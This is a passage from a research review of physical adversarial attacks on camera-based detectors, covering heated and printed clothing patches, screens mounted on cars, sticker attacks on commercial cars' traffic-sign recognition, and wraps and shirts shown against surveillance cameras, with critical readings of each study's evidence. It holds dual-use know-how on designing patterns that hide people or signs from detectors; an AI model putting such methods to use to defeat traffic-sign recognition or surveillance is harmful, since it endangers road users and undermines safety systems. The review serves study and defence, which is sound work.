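The shirt needs one patch that works on both thermal and visible-light cameras. Long and colleagues started with the thermal camera. They described the heated area as a polygon and searched over the number of corners and each corner's distance and direction from the centre. They pasted each candidate shape onto every person in a set of thermal pictures and kept the shapes that hid the most people. They then fixed the outline and optimised the colours inside it against a visible-light detector, using expectation over transformation and a penalty on fine detail.

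The dye therefore didn't restrict the choice of colours at all. The thermal search restricted the area they could fill.

The table gives digital attack success rates in per cent. Each trial uses one person whom the detector finds in the clean picture with a confidence of at least 0.5, and the attack succeeds if pasting on the patch lowers that confidence below 0.5. AdvPatch is the printed patch from 2019, and AdvIB is an earlier attack on thermal detectors.

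| Pictures and patch | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, AdvPatch | 34.6 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| Visible, clothing patch | 54.4 | 49.9 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| Thermal, AdvIB | 72.7 | 75.1 | 70.3 | 65.8 |
| Thermal, clothing patch | 85.4 | 88.6 | 83.3 | 80.2 |

The thermal rates are probably higher because the thermal detectors are easier to fool, since AdvIB also did far better on thermal pictures than AdvPatch did on visible ones. Another possible explanation is that the thermal search came first.

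Long and colleagues made shirts with the ten patches that had worked best in digital tests, each at most 50 centimetres across. They filmed the shirts in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street, using only the visible and thermal cameras of one drone model, the DJI Matrice 4T. In the examples they show, neither detector found the wearer at up to 30 metres, or at angles of up to 35°, though both found other people nearby. Beyond 30 metres, the visible patch became too small and blurred to work well, but the thermal patch still worked well.

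In the abstract of the version presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in real surveillance scenes. They support this with example pictures but give no count of frames for each scene and camera. For visible light, 80% would be a large jump from the 38–54% in the digital test. Choosing the ten best patches or using short distances could explain some of the increase. They did not test a shirt with a plain heated square of the same size, which would have shown how much the optimised shape matters.

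In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues keep the visible and thermal patterns apart on the garment and simulate views from all around the wearer. *AdvDyn* (2026) changes the emissivity $\varepsilon$ instead of the temperature $T$. Its patch has 24 cells whose emissivity can be switched one by one, which allows about 16.8 million patterns if each cell has two states, whereas the heated shirt has one pattern that is either on or off. *AdvDyn* targets only thermal cameras, so it doesn't help with colour.

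### Screens on a car

A screen can show millions of colours and switch between them in a fraction of a second. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) fixed one television-sized screen to the back of a parked car and another to its side. They walked around the car with a phone camera, four metres away, and tried to stop the detector YOLOv2 from reporting a car. They divided the arc of viewing angles into parts and showed a different patch for each, switching the patches by hand during the experiment.

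They left out the non-printability score because they used no printer. Their simulation varied brightness, contrast and noise but not hue, so they in effect assumed that the camera would record the screen's colours faithfully.

The table shows the percentage of video frames in which the detector didn't report a car. The car was filmed from behind over an arc of 45°. Each column is for a different optimiser goal: lowering the detector's confidence that there is any object, its score for "car", or the product of the two.

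| Patches in the arc | Any object | Car | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5 | 62.4 | 74.0 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 81.0 | 67.6 |
| 3 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 63.7 |
| 4 | 25.1 | 17.4 | 51.9 |

Switching helped much less than the paper's title suggests. The best result was 81.0% with two patches and 74.0% with one, and using more than two gave worse results. From the side, a single unchanging patch gave 90%, which matches the "up to 90%" in the abstract, but two patches gave at most 12%. Differences this large suggest that the rates depend a lot on the particular patch and video. Hoory and colleagues don't report how often the detector missed the car when the screens were blank or showed an ordinary picture.

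Over a quarter circle, the best combination succeeded in 80% of frames. It succeeded in 71% of frames on another model of car with a similar colour and in 51% on one with a different colour. The detector YOLOv3 missed the car in at most 13.8% of frames, and the attack didn't transfer at all to two detectors of another type.

All of this took place in an underground car park. At noon on a sunny day, the same attack succeeded in at most 23.2% of frames.

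### Why sunlight defeats a screen

A camera records the light a screen emits plus the light its surface reflects. Suppose a screen emits 300 candelas per square metre where it is bright and 0.3 where it is dark, and its surface reflects 5% of the ambient light evenly in all directions, compared with 80% for white paper. These numbers are invented but realistic.

| | Car park, 100 lux | Sunshine, 50,000 lux |
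|---|---|---|
| Ambient light reflected by the screen | 1.6 | 796 |
| Bright area, total | 302 | 1,096 |
| Dark area, total | 1.9 | 796 |
| Bright divided by dark | 159 | 1.4 |
| White paper next to the screen | 25 | 12,700 |

In sunshine the screen's contrast almost vanishes, as a projector's does. Unlike a printed patch, the screen can also be too dark or too bright for a camera that sets its exposure for the surroundings. In sunshine the whole screen is less than a tenth as bright as white paper, so the camera records a dark, greyish rectangle. In the car park the bright area is twelve times as bright as paper, and the camera may clip its colours to white.

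Many screens also shift in colour when the camera views them from the side. A backlight that dims by flickering rapidly can leave bands in a rolling-shutter picture, much like those that Sayles and colleagues made on purpose. The grid of subpixels can also form moiré with the sensor, as in *Moiré Attack (MA)*. None of the screen experiments described here measures how much each of these effects contributes.

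### Learning how a camera sees a screen

Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, put a small screen on the side of a robot car to display an adversarial patch. The patch was meant to make the detector on a second robot car read a nearby traffic sign as a stop sign, without touching the sign. They first showed many patch-like images on the screen, photographed them, and trained a network with two convolutional layers to predict the photograph from the image file. They then used this network to predict how the patch would look on camera as they optimised it.

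Without the network, the patches worked in simulation but never on the real screen. *TRAP* used a similar learned map for printed patches but doesn't include this comparison. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of colour, though, because the network also learned the screen's contrast and some blur.

The next table gives the percentage of frames, out of about 1000 per sign, in which the detector reported a stop sign instead of the real sign. The changing patch had three versions for different distances.

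| Real sign | Changing patch | Fixed patch | Printed patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9 | 30.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Turn | 27.4 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0 | 15.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Chahe and colleagues blame the printed patch's weak performance on the non-printability score, which limits the colours the patch can use. But the screen patches had a colour map fitted to the screen and camera, while the printed patch had only a generic penalty. A fair comparison would fit a colour map to the printer too.

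### Colour clusters and cardboard people

A screen is also practical for testing, because researchers can show twenty patches in turn at exactly the same place. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, published in November 2025, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues used this to build a repeatable test. They placed a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled light. The camera filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above or below. A black screen and one with random noise served as controls.

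In their own patches, every cluster of pixels has a single colour, and the optimiser regroups the pixels at every step, according to how close they are in position and colour. The effect on the optimisation is simple to state. If $C_k$ is an original pixel value and $\hat C_i$ a value after clustering, then

$$\frac{\partial \hat C_i}{\partial C_k} = \begin{cases} 1/n & \text{if } i \text{ and } k \text{ share a cluster of } n \text{ pixels} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

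Every pixel in a cluster therefore changes by the average of the changes computed for the cluster's individual pixels. If those changes are 3, −1, 2 and 0, all four pixels change by 1. The attack can't use detail within a cluster, which would blur at a distance anyway.

On the cardboard figures, the clustered patches beat AdvPatch at most distances and viewing angles, but the scores were erratic, with large spikes at some distances. With real people who moved and turned, both kinds of patch failed in most positions. All these tests used the detector the patches were made for. The researchers also ran physical tests on other detectors, but write that the results were not good enough to report.

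The comparison with and without the non-printability score comes from a digital test. Lower average precision means a stronger attack, and the detector's output on clean pictures counts as 100.

| Patch | Non-printability score | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | 92.2 |
| AdvPatch | yes | 25.0 |
| AdvPatch method | no | 44.6 |
| Clusters, first version | no | 22.2 |
| Clusters, second version | no | 16.3 |

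The patch made without the penalty was weaker, which is odd because removing the penalty lets the optimiser choose from more patterns without ruling any out. The best possible digital result therefore can't get worse, so the search must have ended at a less effective pattern. Bagley and colleagues made the patch without the penalty themselves, and if they took AdvPatch from the earlier work, the two patches also come from different training runs. With only one patch of each kind, the 20-point gap could easily be due to the run, as some of the early differences between Shrestha and colleagues' decals were.

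The table also affects how large the benefit of clustering seems. The clustered patches had no penalty either, so they should be compared with the score of 44.6, not 25.0. Some of their lead may come from selection, because the two versions came from a sweep over many settings.

### From screen to paper

Testing a patch on a screen reproduces much of the physical problem. The pattern still shrinks with distance and blurs in the lens, and the camera still demosaics, denoises and compresses it. If one patch works better than another on the same screen because its structure is coarser, it will probably also work better when printed.

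Colour carries over less well from screen to print. The screen shows saturated colours that a printer would replace with duller ones, as in Shrestha and colleagues' colour chart. A patch that depends on those colours could perform well on the screen but poorly in print.

White balance also affects prints and screens differently. Suppose a yellowish lamp supplies red, green and blue in the ratio 1 : 0.7 : 0.4, and the camera corrects for it. A grey print reflects the lamp's light in the same ratio, so it comes out grey. A grey area on a screen emits all three equally, so the correction turns it light blue, with pixel values of about (168, 198, 255) at full brightness. A designer who tunes colours on a screen in such a room will therefore adjust for a blue shift that doesn't occur in print.

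Bagley and colleagues write that their patches could equally be put on other media, such as a T-shirt, but they don't test one. Print works better than a screen in sunshine, so a screen result isn't simply an upper limit for print.

### Screen colours that only a camera separates

A screen might also hide a pattern from people while displaying it. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Wengrowski, Dana and colleagues (2016) looked for pairs of screen colours that look the same to a person when shown one after the other but different to a camera. They called these pairs differential metamers and wanted to use them to send hidden messages from a display to a phone, for example in a museum.

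These pairs aren't true metamers, so the name is slightly misleading. An ordinary screen mixes only three lights, and each mixture produces a different set of responses in the eye's three types of receptor, so no two settings match exactly. The pairs work because people are less sensitive than the camera to some small colour changes. Mackiewicz and colleagues note that large mismatches between camera and eye are highly undesirable in a sensor, so camera makers have a reason to keep them small.

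Wengrowski and colleagues found the pairs by trial. They alternated a plain colour with the same colour overlaid with a grid of 144 blocks, each carrying one bit. A block with a slight colour shift stood for 1 and an unchanged block for 0. A pair passed if nobody saw flicker and the camera read every bit. The 922 pairs that passed and the 1558 that failed are points $z$ with six coordinates, three for the base colour and three for the shift. The researchers fitted 50 ellipsoids around the good points, each defined by

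$$z^{T} P z + q^{T} z + r > 0$$

with $P$, $q$ and $r$ chosen to keep the bad points outside. New pairs then come from anywhere inside an ellipsoid.

To send a message in a photograph, they divided the photograph into the same grid and shifted only the pixels in blocks that stood for 1, each by the amount learned for the nearest base colour. The camera recorded the picture with and without the shift and subtracted one recording from the other. The table gives the percentage of bits it read wrongly, averaged over 14 pictures. Guessing would get 50% wrong.

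| Size of shift | Brightness only | Random colour direction | Learned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.9 | 47.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 34.5 | 42.4 | 21.7 |
| 8 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 32.9 | 10.9 |

The learned pairs help most with small shifts, which people are least likely to see. At a shift of 5, the camera still misread about 31 of the 144 bits, although every pair in the training set had worked perfectly on a plain background. The test used one camera and one monitor half a metre apart, with fixed exposure and white balance. In a separate test, changing only the exposure raised the error rate from 22.7% to 27.3%.

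No published attack appears to use colour pairs that match for the eye but differ for cameras. Kwon's ink pairs have this property, but they exist only in a simulation. Sayles and colleagues used fast flicker instead to hide a pattern from people but not from a camera.

Attacking a model this way would also be harder than sending a message. The receiver of a message knows where the grid is and can compare two frames, while an attack has to fool the model with a single frame in which the shift is only a few levels. Such faint perturbations tend to depend on the exact camera, as in Phan and colleagues' screen tests. An attacker would need shifts that fool the model, survive the camera and stay invisible to people, and keeping them invisible rules out many of the colour changes that would help with the other two requirements.

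## Tests on commercial cars and surveillance cameras

In most experiments so far, the researchers chose the camera and could read the output of the model that analysed its pictures. The makers of commercial cars keep the details of the camera, ISP and recognition model secret, and further software decides what to do with the model's output. An attacker usually has to design a pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the car's model.

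*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, which used altered traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks on four cars to find out whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general.

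### Thirty combinations, two successes

Wang and colleagues tested four of these five cars, all from model years 2023 or 2024: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. As agreed with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which four and call the cars C1 to C4.

The three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, use stickers to hide a traffic sign from a detector. All three had transferred between models in earlier physical tests. Their code wasn't public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. The rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5% for RP2 (63.5% in the original paper), 84.5% for SIB (60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (98.8%) against the models they were computed for. Errors in the rebuilding therefore probably don't explain the results on the cars.

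Wang and colleagues computed each attack against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six sticker designs for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed limit sign. They drove the cars past each design three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A run was a success for the attacker if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

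| Car and sign | Stores detected signs | Successful designs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | no | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| C2, stop | yes | 2 of 6 | 6 of 18 |
| C2, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| C3, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| C4, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

The cars displayed every unaltered sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, far below the average of 51.6% that the original papers report for transfer to other models.

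The results in those papers would not have helped an attacker choose the right design. RP2 had the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%, but it worked on C2 when computed against Faster R-CNN, as did SIB when computed against YOLOv5. Both failed when the detectors were swapped. FTE had the highest transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars.

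Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. By the earlier calculation for zero successes, a combination that failed in all three could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, and one that succeeded in all three could have a rate as low as 37%. The low overall rate is much more certain, because 28 of the 30 combinations failed every time.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This figure counts all sales of the five brands, but they tested only one model each from four of them, so "at least" is too strong.

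### Cars that store the signs they detect

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 always behaved as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, whereas these three cars keep it until they have passed the sign's position.

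A single detection during the approach can therefore defeat an attack that hides a sign. For an attack that makes a false sign appear, a single success can be enough. Wang and colleagues express the two cases as

$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-g_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

SysHA is the success rate of a hiding attack over a whole approach, and SysAA is the same rate for an appearing attack. The model can detect an unaltered sign from a distance $d$, which the formula divides into $n$ stretches. In stretch $i$, the hiding attack works in a share $f_i$ of frames and the appearing attack in a share $g_i$. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store a sign, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances. With five chances and an attack that works half the time, a hiding attack succeeds in $0.5^5 \approx 3\%$ of approaches and an appearing attack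 in 97%.

The next table gives the formula's results, as percentages, for the hiding attacks with printed stickers, tested on the research models the stickers were computed for. The last row is an average over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
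| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| **All frames** | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| **Whole approach** | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

RP2 hides the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only a tenth of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that stores detected signs would very probably detect it. This weakness is not visible in the average over all frames.

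The formula treats the chances as independent, which probably makes hiding look harder than it is. A sticker that fools a model at 12 metres is likely to fool it at 11 metres too.

For SIB's appearing version, the formula gives success rates of 87.6% against a known model and 64.2% against unknown ones, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding version. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so appearing attacks, which storage makes easier, remain untested on them.

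### Why the laboratory rates carried over so unevenly

Whether a car stores signs can't explain which cars resisted. All six designs failed on C1, which doesn't store signs, and the only successes were on C2, which does. Wang and colleagues call storage one potential major factor, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% arises because the original papers mostly averaged over video frames, while the car test required the attack to work for a whole approach. Wang and colleagues also tried the attacks on six research models that the stickers weren't computed for. On these models, the stickers hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average, which the formula converts to 12.6% of approaches, much closer to the result on the cars.

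But that 12.6% is based on normal driving speeds. At 5 mph, a car that can detect a sign from 40 metres and needs a second to store it has about 18 chances to do so, compared with fewer than four at 25 mph. By the same formula, a sticker that works 90% of the time would succeed in about 15% of the slow approaches and 69% of the fast ones. A safety rule required the low speed, which made the test harder for the attacker on the three cars with storage and makes the two successes on C2 more impressive.

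The stickers for the two signs came from substitute models trained on different data, so the complete failure on speed limit signs might be due to those models as well as the cars.

The cameras may also have contributed, because a car's colour filters and ISP can differ greatly from those used for ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues could observe only the sign on the car's display, which would look the same whether a sticker failed because the camera changed its colours or because the sticker did not affect the model.

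*REAP* (2023), a benchmark that places patches with realistic perspective and lighting on photographs of real signs, found that success in simpler digital simulations doesn't predict how well a patch works in practice.

### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read number plates. The company says its system can also identify a vehicle by make, model, colour, body style and details such as roof racks, damage and decals (Carscoops, *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*).

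Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City, develops patterns meant to make such software overlook a person or an object. His project, noRecognition, began with clothing. Wilmore (2026) reported in *No Recognition* in June that most of the work was then in simulation. Each simulation started with a picture of a person in plain clothes, replaced only the clothing with a pattern, and compared the model's responses.

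On 7 August 2026, Swearingen presented his first public test at the hacking conference Def Con. He and the video channel Donut Media had wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a pattern and driven it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). The security company Bitdefender wrote that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. At that point the evidence was a single test, and Donut Media had not yet released its video.

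The video showed a more limited success, according to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026). When the car had no wrap, the camera's software detected it as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. The software still detected the car when its body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

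In the test, one Flock camera failed to trigger on one small car with its body and windows covered, but the pattern may not have been the reason. Windows are among the most recognisable parts of a car, and covering them in plain grey might have had the same effect. A second wrap covering the same area in a plain colour would have tested this, like the size-matched control for roof decals. Swearingen's simulations included such a comparison for clothing, but Carscoops mentions none for the car.

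The explanation for the missed detection is also partly an inference. Swearingen states that the camera doesn't save a picture when its confidence is below 75%. If that is right, a fall from 76% to 74% would count as a complete success, and a much larger fall, from 95% to 76%, as a failure. The confidence at each stage of wrapping would therefore be more informative than whether the camera triggered. Carscoops says Flock's cameras also respond to wheels and heat, but not how anyone established this. Neither of its two articles includes a response from Flock.

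Claims about other systems rest on simulation. TechSpot reports that Swearingen's patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tested, including software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon body cameras and Clearview AI. A company's finished product may use different training data, thresholds and cameras from the open-source model. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen said he had beaten every model he tested but was still searching for one pattern that works on many at once.

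The 31 million digital tests don't make success on a new camera much more likely. A search that large will find patterns that exploit peculiarities of the models it uses, so the patterns need to be tested on models not used in the search.

Swearingen also has a commercial interest in the result. By the end of August, his crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing had raised more than $130,000, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. The security expert Bruce Schneier worries that clothing sold to defeat facial recognition is mostly for show. "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology," he writes in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026).

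### A shirt in front of the artist's own camera

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes after the city's police installed cameras with object recognition near the underground station Kottbusser Tor. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying it. A detector drew a box labelled "PERSON" around him on a screen. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. He repeated this with the same result.

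The repetition makes it unlikely that the box vanished by coincidence. But Koebler held the shirt up instead of wearing it, so it may have covered more of him than a worn shirt would. He doesn't report trying a plain shirt, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from hiding part of his body.

Weckert had installed YOLO on his own camera and changed the pattern step by step to lower YOLO's confidence that it was detecting a person. Koebler doesn't name the version of YOLO. Weckert expects to need a new pattern for every new version. The police haven't disclosed which model their cameras use, so Weckert says he can't be certain that the shirt works on them. The article's headline refers to surveillance cameras in general, which is broader than the demonstration or Weckert's claim.

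If clothing designed to evade detection doesn't work, it may not matter much for an art project, but people may also wear it because they need protection. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) warns that people who rely on such tools could be in danger if the tools fail, and criticises researchers for public claims that go beyond their physical tests.

### One patch, many positions

A demonstration like Weckert's uses one or a few positions, but a patch can fail from others even if the camera reproduces its colours perfectly. A square patch that is 40 pixels wide in the picture when it faces a camera three metres away is only 20 pixels wide from six metres. If it also turns 60° to the side, its width halves again. That leaves about 10 by 20 pixels, an eighth of the original number, so much of the pattern is lost.

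*AdvScene* (May 2026) measures this effect in its reconstructed scenes. Each scene is a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs fitted to photographs, and the patch stays the same in every rendering. The outcome is a set of conditions, which the paper calls the operational envelope:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Each $\theta$ describes the camera's position, direction and zoom, $\Theta$ is the full range of these conditions, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds at $\theta$. An ordinary success rate reduces the results across these conditions to a single number that depends on which ones the researchers happened to sample.

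The tests covered 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, with over 2,400 images per scene. Patches often worked only in a narrow range of positions, and in the driving scenes this range also depended on the direction of view and the victim model. Even with the same printer, lamp and sensor, a change in viewing geometry can make a successful patch fail completely.

To check the renderings, the researchers photographed real patches in seven scenes. On the paper's measure, success rates in the renderings agreed with those in the photographs by 99.30%. The usual method, which warps a flat patch and pastes it into a picture, scored 93.54%. The gap looks small because the measure combines all positions. In close views from the side, the pasted patch could succeed often where the real one almost never worked.

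Simulating changes of viewpoint while designing a patch widened the range of positions in which it worked, but the non-printability score had little effect on that range. The result for the score is weak evidence about its value, because the large rendered tests did not involve a printer, which could have altered the colours.

*AdvScene* covers flat, printed patches in mostly static scenes. It doesn't model wraps that curve around a car or shirts that crease as the wearer walks.

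### Separating the camera from the model

To isolate the camera's effect, a test must change the camera and keep the object, position, light and model the same. The six-camera test of the printed patch CAP did this. The tests of FLASH measured brightness in the recorded pictures, without relying on a victim model.

The test on four cars can't isolate the camera's effect, because each car has its own camera, recognition model and rules for storing signs. Any of these could explain the difference between C1 and C2. The Flock and Weckert demonstrations each used a single camera, so neither compares cameras. *AdvScene* keeps the patch's designed colours fixed to isolate the effect of viewpoint, so it can't show how another sensor or ISP would change those colours.

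Researchers could narrow down why an attack fails against a commercial car if they had the pictures from its camera. Yuan and colleagues took the first step with fluorescent ink by filming signs through a Tesla's cameras and analysing the videos with their own models. For a sticker computed against YOLOv5, researchers could run YOLOv5 on the car's pictures of the sign. If YOLOv5 missed the sign but the car displayed it, the sticker's effect would have survived the camera, and the car's own model or stored detections would explain the failure. If YOLOv5 found the sign, the camera or the viewing conditions would be the more likely cause. Photographing the sign from the same position with a camera on which the sticker is known to work could help show which.
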